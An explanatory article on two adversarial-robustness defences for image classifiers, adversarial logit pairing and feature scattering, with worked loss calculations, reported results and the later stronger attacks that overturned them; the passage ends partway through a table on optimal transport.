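# Adversarial logit pairing and feature scattering: how they work and why stronger attacks overturned their results

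## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the limits of a robustness score

Adversarial logit pairing and feature scattering are methods for training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Both methods aim to give an image and its attacked version similar internal representations in the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed logit pairing, and feature scattering followed in 2019. Both methods initially had unusually high robustness scores, but stronger attacks later lowered them.

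Very small changes to an input can fool a classifier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled a photograph by shifting each of its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

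### What the attacker may do

A threat model defines what an attacker is trying to achieve, what they know and what they may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The usual limit on change is a cap on how far any single pixel value may move, known as an L-infinity budget. If $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the attacked one, the rule is

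$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon .$$

Researchers often write the perturbation budget ε as a fraction of 255, because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At ε = 8/255, the attacker may shift every value in the image at once, each by up to eight levels. That budget is common for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Work on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, often allows 16/255, and work on the handwritten digits of MNIST allows 76.5/255. Real attackers need not respect any such cap, but Carlini and colleagues argue that it is still worth studying because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

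A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks that access. Kannan and colleagues allow their black-box attacker no queries to the model, while others allow some. Even without queries, the attacker can build adversarial examples against a substitute model, and these often transfer to the real one. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks under the same budget, but the reverse does not hold, so the white-box figure is the one to look for first.

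The attacker's aim matters as much as the budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label chosen in advance. Every successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted one, but many untargeted successes would fail as targeted attacks. For example, if a photograph shows a German shepherd and the target is "teapot", an attack that makes the model answer "Doberman" succeeds only as an untargeted attack. Because targeted attacks are harder to carry out, a defence that resists only those offers a weaker guarantee than one that also resists untargeted attacks.

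The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks caused some confusion on ImageNet. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred targeted attacks there, arguing that confusing two similar dog breeds is hardly a meaningful error and that hitting a chosen target better demonstrates an attack's strength. Kannan and colleagues adopted the recommendation for both testing and training. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, replied that advice on how to evaluate an attack does not carry over to showing that a defence is secure. (Athalye co-wrote both papers.) However, Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, because the two kinds of attack optimise different quantities, so it is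 worth trying both.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier's inner layers turn an image into features, the activations that serve as its representation of the input. The last layer turns the features into logits, one score $z_k$ for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The cross-entropy loss for an image whose correct class is $y$ is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero.

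The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if that class is correct. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 keeps the same predicted label but cuts the loss to 0.02. A penalty on logits can therefore change the loss, and the gradients an attacker uses, without changing any predictions on clean images.

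### Projected gradient descent, worked by hand

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker can run the same machinery the other way, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step, moving every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

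$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and α for the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target class and changes the plus sign to a minus, so that each step aims to lower the loss on that class. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a restart is a new run from another such point.

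A model with three input pixels and two classes is small enough to attack by hand. Let the logit of the correct class be $4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 0.7$ and the other logit be 0, so the model is right whenever the first logit is positive. Take the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), a budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.06 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no random start. The first logit is 0.7. The gradient of the loss is the weight vector (4, −3, 2) multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class, or about (−1.33, 1.00, −0.66). Its signs are (−, +, −), so the attack lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second.

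| | Pixels | Logit of correct class | Its probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| After step 1 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| After step 2 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The second step would have brought each pixel's total change to 0.12, but the projection reduced it to 0.1. The model now gives the wrong label. If the attacker had stopped after one step, the image would have counted as robust.

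For a linear model like this one, the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step of size ε finds the worst case, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. The step moves the logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. That sum grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with absolute weights averaging only 0.01, a budget of 8/255 could move the logit by about 0.96. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, and the best direction can change from one point to the next, so attacking them takes several steps and sometimes several starting points.

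### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the resulting images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet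 the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure steadily lowered the adversarial loss. It required large networks; small ones trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

Many later defences use a variant that mixes clean and adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already given the two kinds of loss equal weight in 2014. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions, and counted each attacked image at 0.3 of the weight of a clean one. Kannan and colleagues combined the mixture with PGD and called it mixed-minibatch PGD:

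$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + L(\theta, x, y)\Big].$$

The second term helps to preserve clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. It also changes the problem, since the original min-max objective has no term for clean images. How much this reduces robustness seems to depend on the dataset. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) compared training on the mixture with training on purely adversarial batches, using a budget of 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the mixture gave higher clean accuracy (73.8% against 65.7%) and about equal accuracy under the strongest attack (7.3% against 6.7%). On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it again gave higher clean accuracy (46.3% against 41.2%) but lower accuracy under attack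 (9.4% against 16.3%).

Either version takes a lot of compute, because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. A common rule of thumb is that training with N attack steps takes about N times as long as ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a more exact count for ten steps with TRADES, a loss that also compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. An ordinary training iteration takes about as much compute as three forward passes. With TRADES, the attack takes as much as 21 and the loss another six, for a total of 27, or nine times the ordinary amount. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues needed about six days and 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

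Attacks that need less computation are therefore attractive for training, and they sometimes work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 models on a one-step attack with a random start and a budget of 8/255. With a step size of 10/255, the model trained in about 12 minutes and kept 46.06% accuracy against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. With a step size of 16/255, accuracy under the same PGD attack was zero. The model that failed had slightly higher clean accuracy (86.05% against 83.81%), so the failure could not be detected from clean accuracy.

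### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack. The quantity of real interest is worst-case accuracy, the share of test images for which no allowed change at all produces an error. An attack examines only a few of the allowed changes. When it finds an error, the question is settled for that image. When it finds none, an adversarial example may still exist somewhere the attack did not look. So for any attack,

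$$\text{worst-case accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under that attack},$$

and a weak attack can only make a model look better than it is. Checking every possibility is hopeless. At 8/255 each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows roughly $10^{3780}$ different images.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the effect on a sound defence. The same network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. If the paper had reported only the one-step attack, it would have overstated the model's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

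For unsound defences, the gap between measured and true robustness can be nearly the whole score. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true worst-case loss and the loss measured with that attack. They retested several defences with an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs instead of computing gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to under 10% for PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that cleans up images before classifying them, and from 75% to zero for a denoising defence for ImageNet.

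Certified methods prove a lower bound on the robustness score, which no attack within the budget can push the score below. Mosbach and colleagues observe that these bounds are usually too low to be useful unless the training was designed to raise them, and that such training may interfere with the defence under test. Most claims therefore still rest on attacks. Even AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks from 2020, yields only an upper bound. This has some practical importance because the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that guarantees derived from ineffective tests may be invalid.

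### Gradient masking

An attack can be weak because it uses too few steps or because of a property of the model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that deprive an attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then makes little or no progress towards them, so the robustness score rises although the model is no safer.

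A model can get a misleadingly high robustness score without anyone intending it. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on a one-step attack, and its accuracy against that attack at ε = 16/255 was 73.9%, close to its clean accuracy. Against an iterative version of the attack, its accuracy was 1.5%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why. Training on a one-step attack rewards a low loss at the point the attack picks. A network can achieve this by removing the adversarial examples near each image, or by bending its loss surface close to the image so that the single step lands somewhere harmless. This model had done the latter. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Making a small random move before computing the gradient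 escaped the bent region and made the one-step attack much stronger.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, and its claims held up. Kannan and colleagues chose it as the base for adversarial logit pairing because of that record.

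## Building a logit pairing loss

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds one term to the loss of adversarial training. The term measures how far a network's logits move when an attack alters an image, and training reduces it along with the classification loss. In the version that Kannan and colleagues recommend, a training step runs as follows:

1. PGD attacks the current network and produces an adversarial copy of every image in the batch.
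2. The network computes logits for the clean images and for the copies.
3. The classification loss is the cross-entropy on both versions, with the correct labels.
4. The pairing loss is the squared distance between each clean image's logits and those of its own copy, averaged over the pairs.
5. The optimiser updates the weights to reduce the classification loss plus λ times the pairing loss.

For a batch $\mathbb{M}$ of $m$ clean images $x^{(i)}$ with copies $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$, the full loss is

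$$J(\mathbb{M}, \theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x^{(i)};\theta) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)};\theta) \big\|_2^2 .$$

The function $f$ maps an image to its logits, and $J$ is the classification loss plus any standard extra terms, such as a penalty on large weights. Kannan and colleagues suggest that other distances, such as the sum of absolute differences, would also be suitable.

ALP also exists in a version that leaves the adversarial copies out of the classification loss. Engstrom and colleagues write the objective that way:

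$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(\theta, x),\, f(\theta, x+\delta^*)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\delta^*$ is the change found by the attack. Here the attack influences the weights only through the pairing term. As Mosbach and colleagues point out, Kannan and colleagues mainly argue for the mixture of clean and adversarial images. Anyone judging a result for "ALP" should therefore check which of the two losses it used.

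### A worked example

Suppose a model has three classes and the first is correct. The clean image gets logits of (4, 1, 0), and an attack changes them to (1, 3, 0). The differences are 3, −2 and 0, so the squared distance is 9 + 4 + 0 = 13.

| | Logits | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Squared distance from clean logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 |
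| Adversarial copy | 1, 3, 0 | 0.11, 0.84, 0.04 | 2.17 | 13 |
| Adversarial copy, 5 added to each logit | 6, 8, 5 | 0.11, 0.84, 0.04 | 2.17 | 78 |

With λ = 0.5, the pairing term contributes 6.5 to the total loss and the two cross-entropies together contribute 2.24. These proportions depend on whether the code sums or averages the squared differences over the classes. Averaging would reduce the 13 to 4.3. With ImageNet's thousand classes, it would divide the penalty by a thousand, so the same λ may have a very different effect in another codebase.

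The pairing loss acts on both images because its gradient flows through both sets of logits. For the adversarial copy, it works in the same direction as cross-entropy, raising the first logit and lowering the second. For the clean image's correct logit, the two losses conflict. Cross-entropy has a slope of −0.06, which raises the logit slightly, while the squared distance has a slope of 6 before multiplication by λ, which lowers it. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) argues that this effect on the clean logits is the main thing ALP does, which would make it largely a way of shrinking logits.

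The last row of the table shows how logit pairing differs from a penalty on probabilities. Adding 5 to every adversarial logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the squared distance from 13 to 78. About 65 of the 78 comes from the difference between the average clean logit and the average adversarial logit, which does not affect the prediction.

The usual penalty on probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For clean probabilities $p$ and adversarial probabilities $q$ it is

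$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

In the example it equals 1.82 before and after the shift. It also depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 2.24, whereas the squared distance between logits is the same in either order.

### Earlier penalties of the same kind

Training a network to give similar outputs for an image and an altered copy was already an established idea in 2018. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted networks that would give steady answers when someone compressed, resized or cropped a picture. (Goodfellow is an author of both that paper and the ALP paper.) They made a copy of each image with random Gaussian noise and minimised

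$$L_0(x;\theta) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss for the original task and $\alpha$ plays the part of λ. For classification, $D$ compared the two sets of probabilities. For image search, it was the distance between two feature vectors.

Zheng and colleagues left the noisy copies out of $L_0$. When they used noisy images as ordinary training examples, the network underfitted, and its score on an image-ranking task fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 with the strongest noise. The clean-only version of ALP has the same structure but uses PGD in place of random noise.

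Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced random noise with a search for the most damaging change. It looks for the small change $r$ that moves the model's predicted probabilities furthest from its current prediction on the clean image:

$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D\big[p(y|x,\hat\theta),\; p(y|x+r)\big].$$

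Training then penalises the same divergence at that point. Neither step needs the correct label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) say in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that the method needs at most three times the computation of ordinary training, because a fast approximation finds the direction. They aimed to reduce test error when labels are scarce, not to resist attackers.

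While designing ALP, Kannan and colleagues tried virtual adversarial training as a defence on MNIST. It improved on plain adversarial training, but ALP did better across several settings and also beat a version with the KL divergence reversed. They offer two possible reasons. One is that the KL divergence's gradients can saturate. Its slope on any adversarial logit is $q_k - p_k$, which never exceeds 1 in size, whereas the slope of the squared distance keeps growing with the gap. The other is the shift shown in the table. Logit pairing draws both sets of logits towards the same average, which adds no information to the probabilities but may change how training proceeds. They tested neither explanation experimentally. TRADES, which compares probabilities, later outperformed ALP, and *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared against TRADES rather than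 ALP for that reason.

The closest precursor is the conditional variance penalty of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*. They studied classifiers that rely on incidental properties of an image. In one example, a network learned to detect eyeglasses from training photographs that were lower in quality when the person wore glasses. Its error rate was 2% on similar photographs and 65% on photographs that reversed the link between glasses and quality.

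Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen addressed this by grouping images that show the same object and carry the same label, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses, and penalising the variance of the logits within each group. They also applied the penalty to altered copies of one original image. For a group of two, the variance is exactly a quarter of the squared distance, or 3.25 in the worked example, so the penalty becomes the ALP term with a different λ. They did not study bounded adversarial examples. Kannan and colleagues added the use of PGD to make the second image and tested the method under attack.

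### The case for pairing

Kannan and colleagues argue that adversarial training leaves out useful information. If an attack perturbs a picture of a cat until the model classifies it as a dog, adversarial training teaches the model to classify the perturbed picture as a cat. It gives the model no signal that this picture is closer to the original than to any other picture of a cat. ALP supplies that signal by training the model to produce similar logits for the original and perturbed pictures.

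The label on its own constrains only the correct class. A model could classify both the clean and the adversarial image as a cat but rank "dog" second for one and "lorry" second for the other. Cross-entropy would penalise this very little if "cat" had nearly all the probability, but the pairing loss would penalise it as long as the logits differed. Kannan and colleagues expect this to favour logits that depend on meaningful features of the image, such as the position of the cat's ears, rather than on the spurious directions that an attack exploits. They also compare ALP to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. In ALP, knowledge would pass both ways between the clean and the adversarial images.

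They present this as a hypothesis, and one of their experiments counts against it. To test how much it helped to match each image with its own adversarial copy, they tried pairing images at random. To their surprise, random pairs also gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Random pairs should have helped little if the link between an image and its copy were what mattered.

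### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

The random version is clean logit pairing (CLP). It uses no adversarial examples, and the two images in a pair usually belong to different classes. With a batch of $m$ clean images, the first half pairs with the second:

$$J^{(\text{clean})}(\mathbb{M}, \theta) + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \big\| f(x^{(i)};\theta) - f(x^{(i+m/2)};\theta) \big\|_2^2 .$$

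At first sight this loss works against classification, since a classifier has to give different logits to a cat and a lorry. A little algebra shows what it rewards. For two images drawn independently,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| f(x) - f(x') \big\|_2^2 = 2\sum_k \mathrm{Var}\big(f_k(x)\big),$$

so CLP penalises the spread of each logit across the dataset. If each logit averages zero, the right-hand side is simply twice the average squared size of the logits. Kannan and colleagues suspected something similar, namely that CLP was producing smaller logits and so discouraging overconfidence.

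They tested the idea by dropping the pairs and penalising the size of the logits directly, a method they call logit squeezing. Their paper describes it in words; Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write it as a formula, which in the present notation is

$$J^{(\text{clean})}(\mathbb{M}, \theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x^{(i)};\theta) \big\|_p ,$$

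where $p$ selects the norm. On MNIST, squeezing gave slightly higher accuracy under PGD than CLP did.

CLP and logit squeezing are attractive because they add little computation to training. Neither needs an attack, and the extra computation grows with the number of classes, but not with the size of the network, the size of the images or the number of attack steps. Kannan and colleagues hoped that defences requiring so little compute would see wider use. ALP takes as much compute as adversarial training, since it too runs a PGD attack at every training step. Its pairing term adds almost no computation, because training on the mixture already produces both sets of logits.

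CLP and logit squeezing both relied on adding Gaussian noise to the training images, which makes it harder to tell how much the losses themselves contributed. On MNIST, the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%. Kannan and colleagues released no CLP or squeezing models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own and found that stronger attacks removed nearly all of the apparent robustness. They set the loss weight λ to 0.5 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10 for both methods. On Tiny ImageNet, they used 0.25 for CLP and 0.05 for squeezing.

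### Settings and reported results

On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues found that ALP worked about equally well with any λ from roughly 0.2 to 1, and they used 1 for their final model. On SVHN, most values from 0.5 to 1 worked, and they used 0.5. Values above 2 gave no benefit over plain adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues do not state a weight for ImageNet, but Mosbach and colleagues give λ = 0.5 for a released model pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on Tiny ImageNet.

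The table compares the pairing methods with mixed-minibatch PGD, the baseline without a pairing loss. All figures are from Kannan and colleagues.

| Dataset | Method | White-box accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixed-minibatch PGD | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | ALP | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | Mixed-minibatch PGD | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
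| SVHN | ALP | 46.9% | 56.2% | 96.2% |
| SVHN | CLP | 39.1% | 55.8% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | Mixed-minibatch PGD | 3.9% | 36.5% | not given |
| ImageNet | ALP | 27.9% | 46.7% | about 72% |

The attack on MNIST had a budget of 76.5/255 and took 40 steps of 2.55/255 from one random start. On SVHN, the budget was 12/255, with ten steps of 3/255. ALP's gains were modest, at 3.2 percentage points on MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN. Logit squeezing and CLP did worse than the baseline against white-box attacks but slightly better against black-box ones, and they needed a small fraction of the training compute.

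The ImageNet result drew the most attention. Kannan and colleagues trained Inception-v3, a standard image network, with targeted attacks. They tested it with eight kinds of targeted attack, some aimed at a random class and others at the class the model gave the lowest probability, and reported the lowest of the eight accuracies. The attacks used budgets of up to 16/255, step sizes of up to 2/255 and up to ten steps.

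Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255, but a random start can put it 32/255 from the far edge of the allowed region. So even with perfect gradients, the attack was too short to reach every corner of that region. Engstrom and colleagues later used a longer attack to reduce a released ALP model's accuracy to 0.6%.

The size of the ImageNet gain also depends on the comparison. The abstract gives an improvement from 1.5% to 27.9%, but the 1.5% is from an earlier defence by Kurakin and colleagues. The paper's own baseline scored 3.9%, which turned out to be low for adversarial training. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-101, another standard image network, on adversarial images alone with no pairing loss, and it kept 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step targeted PGD attack with the same 16/255 budget.

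Xie and colleagues caution that their comparison with ALP is between whole systems, since the networks and implementations differ. The networks probably explain little of the gap, because Kannan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-101 with ALP and it scored 30.2%. Targeted training can't explain it either, because both groups used targeted attacks. Xie and colleagues did use a stronger training attack, with 30 steps, and larger batches of 4,096 images against 1,600. The baseline needs as much care as the new method, because much of ALP's 24-point gain may reflect how badly the baseline had trained. Kannan and colleagues had no well-trained baseline on ImageNet to rule that out.

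### Black-box claims and the comparison with other regularisers

The competing defence against black-box attacks on ImageNet was ensemble adversarial training by Tramèr and colleagues, which trains a network on attacks made against other models. Its reported black-box accuracy was 66.6%, but this fell to 47.1% when Kannan and colleagues transferred attacks built against one of their ALP models. The result mattered beyond ALP because all ten of the top defence teams in a 2017 competition had used ensemble adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the attacks transferred well because the source model had trained on multi-step attacks, and they recommended using such models as the source in future black-box tests.

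In the paper's results table, ALP's black-box accuracy is 46.7%, slightly below the rival's 47.1%. The text gives 47.1% for ALP as well, apparently by mistake. Either figure supports the claim of a rough tie. The result depended on the network. The ResNet-101 trained with ALP had a higher white-box score than the Inception model, but its black-box score was only 36.0%.

Kannan and colleagues also compared ALP with two training methods that had shown some benefit against adversarial examples. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. Under PGD on ImageNet, the ResNet-101 scored 1.6% with label smoothing, 0.1% with mixup and 30.2% with ALP.

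This comparison is weak evidence about the pairing loss because ALP includes full adversarial training, while neither label smoothing nor mixup, as the paper describes them, trains on adversarial examples. A more informative test would have added label smoothing or mixup to the same adversarial training and compared the results with ALP. Logit squeezing would also have been a good method to include, since it shrinks the logits directly. Label smoothing constrains only the probabilities, so the logits can still be very large as long as the gaps between them stay moderate.

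### Limits stated in the original paper

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that their models' true robustness was close to what they measured, and that the certification methods of the time could not provide one. They wrote that future attacks might defeat their defences and that these were not yet enough to secure a real system. They also said they had chosen the cap on pixel changes because it makes benchmarking easier.

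*Adversarial Logit Pairing* notes that ALP does not depend on any particular attack, so a stronger one could replace PGD in the first step of the recipe. It also suggests matching the intermediate features of clean and adversarial images during training, instead of their logits.

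## Building a feature scattering defence

Feature scattering also compares clean and altered images inside the network, but it uses the comparison to construct the training attack, whereas ALP uses it as a penalty. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, perturb a whole batch together, so that the network's outputs on the perturbed images lie far from its outputs on the clean ones. One training step runs as follows:

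1. Random noise within the perturbation budget moves every image in the batch to a starting point.
2. The network computes its outputs for the clean images and for the noisy copies.
3. A solver finds the cheapest way to match the two sets of outputs. The cost of that match is the distance between the batches.
4. One gradient-sign step of size ε changes the pixels of the copies to increase this distance, and a projection returns them to the budget.
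5. The optimiser updates the weights to reduce the cross-entropy on the perturbed copies, using their correct labels with heavy label smoothing.

The loss that the optimiser minimises has no pairing term and no λ, and it uses neither the distance from step 3 nor the clean images. If the trained network gives similar outputs for an image and its perturbed copy, this is only because it has learned to give both the same label.

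### Label leaking

Zhang and Wang address a problem called label leaking by using no labels in steps 3 and 4. Ordinary adversarial training uses the correct label to build each attack, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. A network can then learn to infer the label from the perturbation instead of becoming robust to it.

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking on ImageNet. They trained a model on the fast gradient sign method and tested it with the same attack at 8/255. The model classified 88.7% of the attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of the clean ones. They define a label as leaked if the model classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when a corresponding attack does not. They believe this happens because a one-step attack that uses the true label changes the pixels in a simple, predictable way. When they trained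 and tested with a one-step attack aimed at the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, accuracy was lower on attacked images (73.4%) than on clean ones (77.3%), as expected.

Label leaking can also be too small to notice. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older MNIST classifier and found that it leaked labels on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

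Label leaking is a weaker argument against PGD training than against one-step training. Kurakin and colleagues found that it vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because these attacks produce more varied and less predictable examples. Zhang and Wang's main baseline is adversarial training with a seven-step attack, so leaking is unlikely to limit its robustness.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, also pointed out in the published reviews (2019) that there are simpler ways to keep the true label out of an attack. One is to attack the label that the model predicts. Kurakin and colleagues recommended this for testing, but it worked badly for training. The resulting model scored 40.9% under a one-step attack at 8/255, compared with 37.9% for a model with no adversarial training. Training with attacks towards a random class worked much better,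 scoring 76.5%.

Zhang and Wang tried the random-class remedy on CIFAR-10 at the reviewers' request. It scored 49.9% under PGD with 100 steps, compared with 44.8% for their standard baseline and more than 66% for feature scattering. If their measurements are right, most of feature scattering's advantage must come from something other than hiding the label.

Zhang and Wang also give a geometric argument on their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training* (2019). Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, often called the data manifold. An attack that uses labels pushes every image towards the current decision boundary. The perturbed data tilt away from their original shape where the boundary is close to the manifold, and shrink towards the boundary where it is far away. Many adversarial examples also end up crowded into the same region. Training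 on them teaches the network about a distorted version of the data. Feature scattering is meant to take account of the relations between images, which random noise ignores, without tying every perturbation to the boundary. The argument is an unproven intuition about high-dimensional data, illustrated with a two-dimensional drawing.

### The cost of matching two images

The distance between batches starts from a cost for each pair of one clean image and one perturbed image. Zhang and Wang use cosine distance:

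$$c(x_i, x'_j) = 1 - \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|_2\,\|f(x'_j)\|_2} .$$

The cosine distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Despite the method's name, $f$ gives the logits in the experiments, not the activations of an earlier layer. Zhang and Wang describe this as a design choice and say other layers and distances would also fit the framework.

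Unlike ALP's squared distance, cosine distance does not change when the logits are scaled up, so an attack cannot increase it just by making them proportionally larger. In the three-class example used for ALP, the clean logits (4, 1, 0) and adversarial logits (1, 3, 0) have a cosine distance of 0.46. Doubling the adversarial logits to (2, 6, 0) leaves this unchanged but raises the squared distance from 13 to 29. An attack can still change the cosine distance without changing any probabilities. For example, adding 5 to each of the original adversarial logits gives (6, 8, 5) and reduces the distance to 0.31.

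### Optimal transport on a batch of two

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one collection of weights onto another at the lowest total cost. Here each of the $n$ clean images holds a weight of $1/n$, and each perturbed image must receive a weight of $1/n$. A transport plan $T$ lists how much weight goes from each clean image $i$ to each perturbed image $j$. The distance between the clean batch μ and the perturbed batch ν is the cost of the cheapest plan:

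$$D(\mu,\nu) = \min_{T \ge 0}\; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(x_i, x'_j) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac1n,\;\; \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac1n .$$

A batch of two images is enough to see what the minimum does. Suppose the costs are

| | Copy of image 1 | Copy of image 2 |
|---|---|---|
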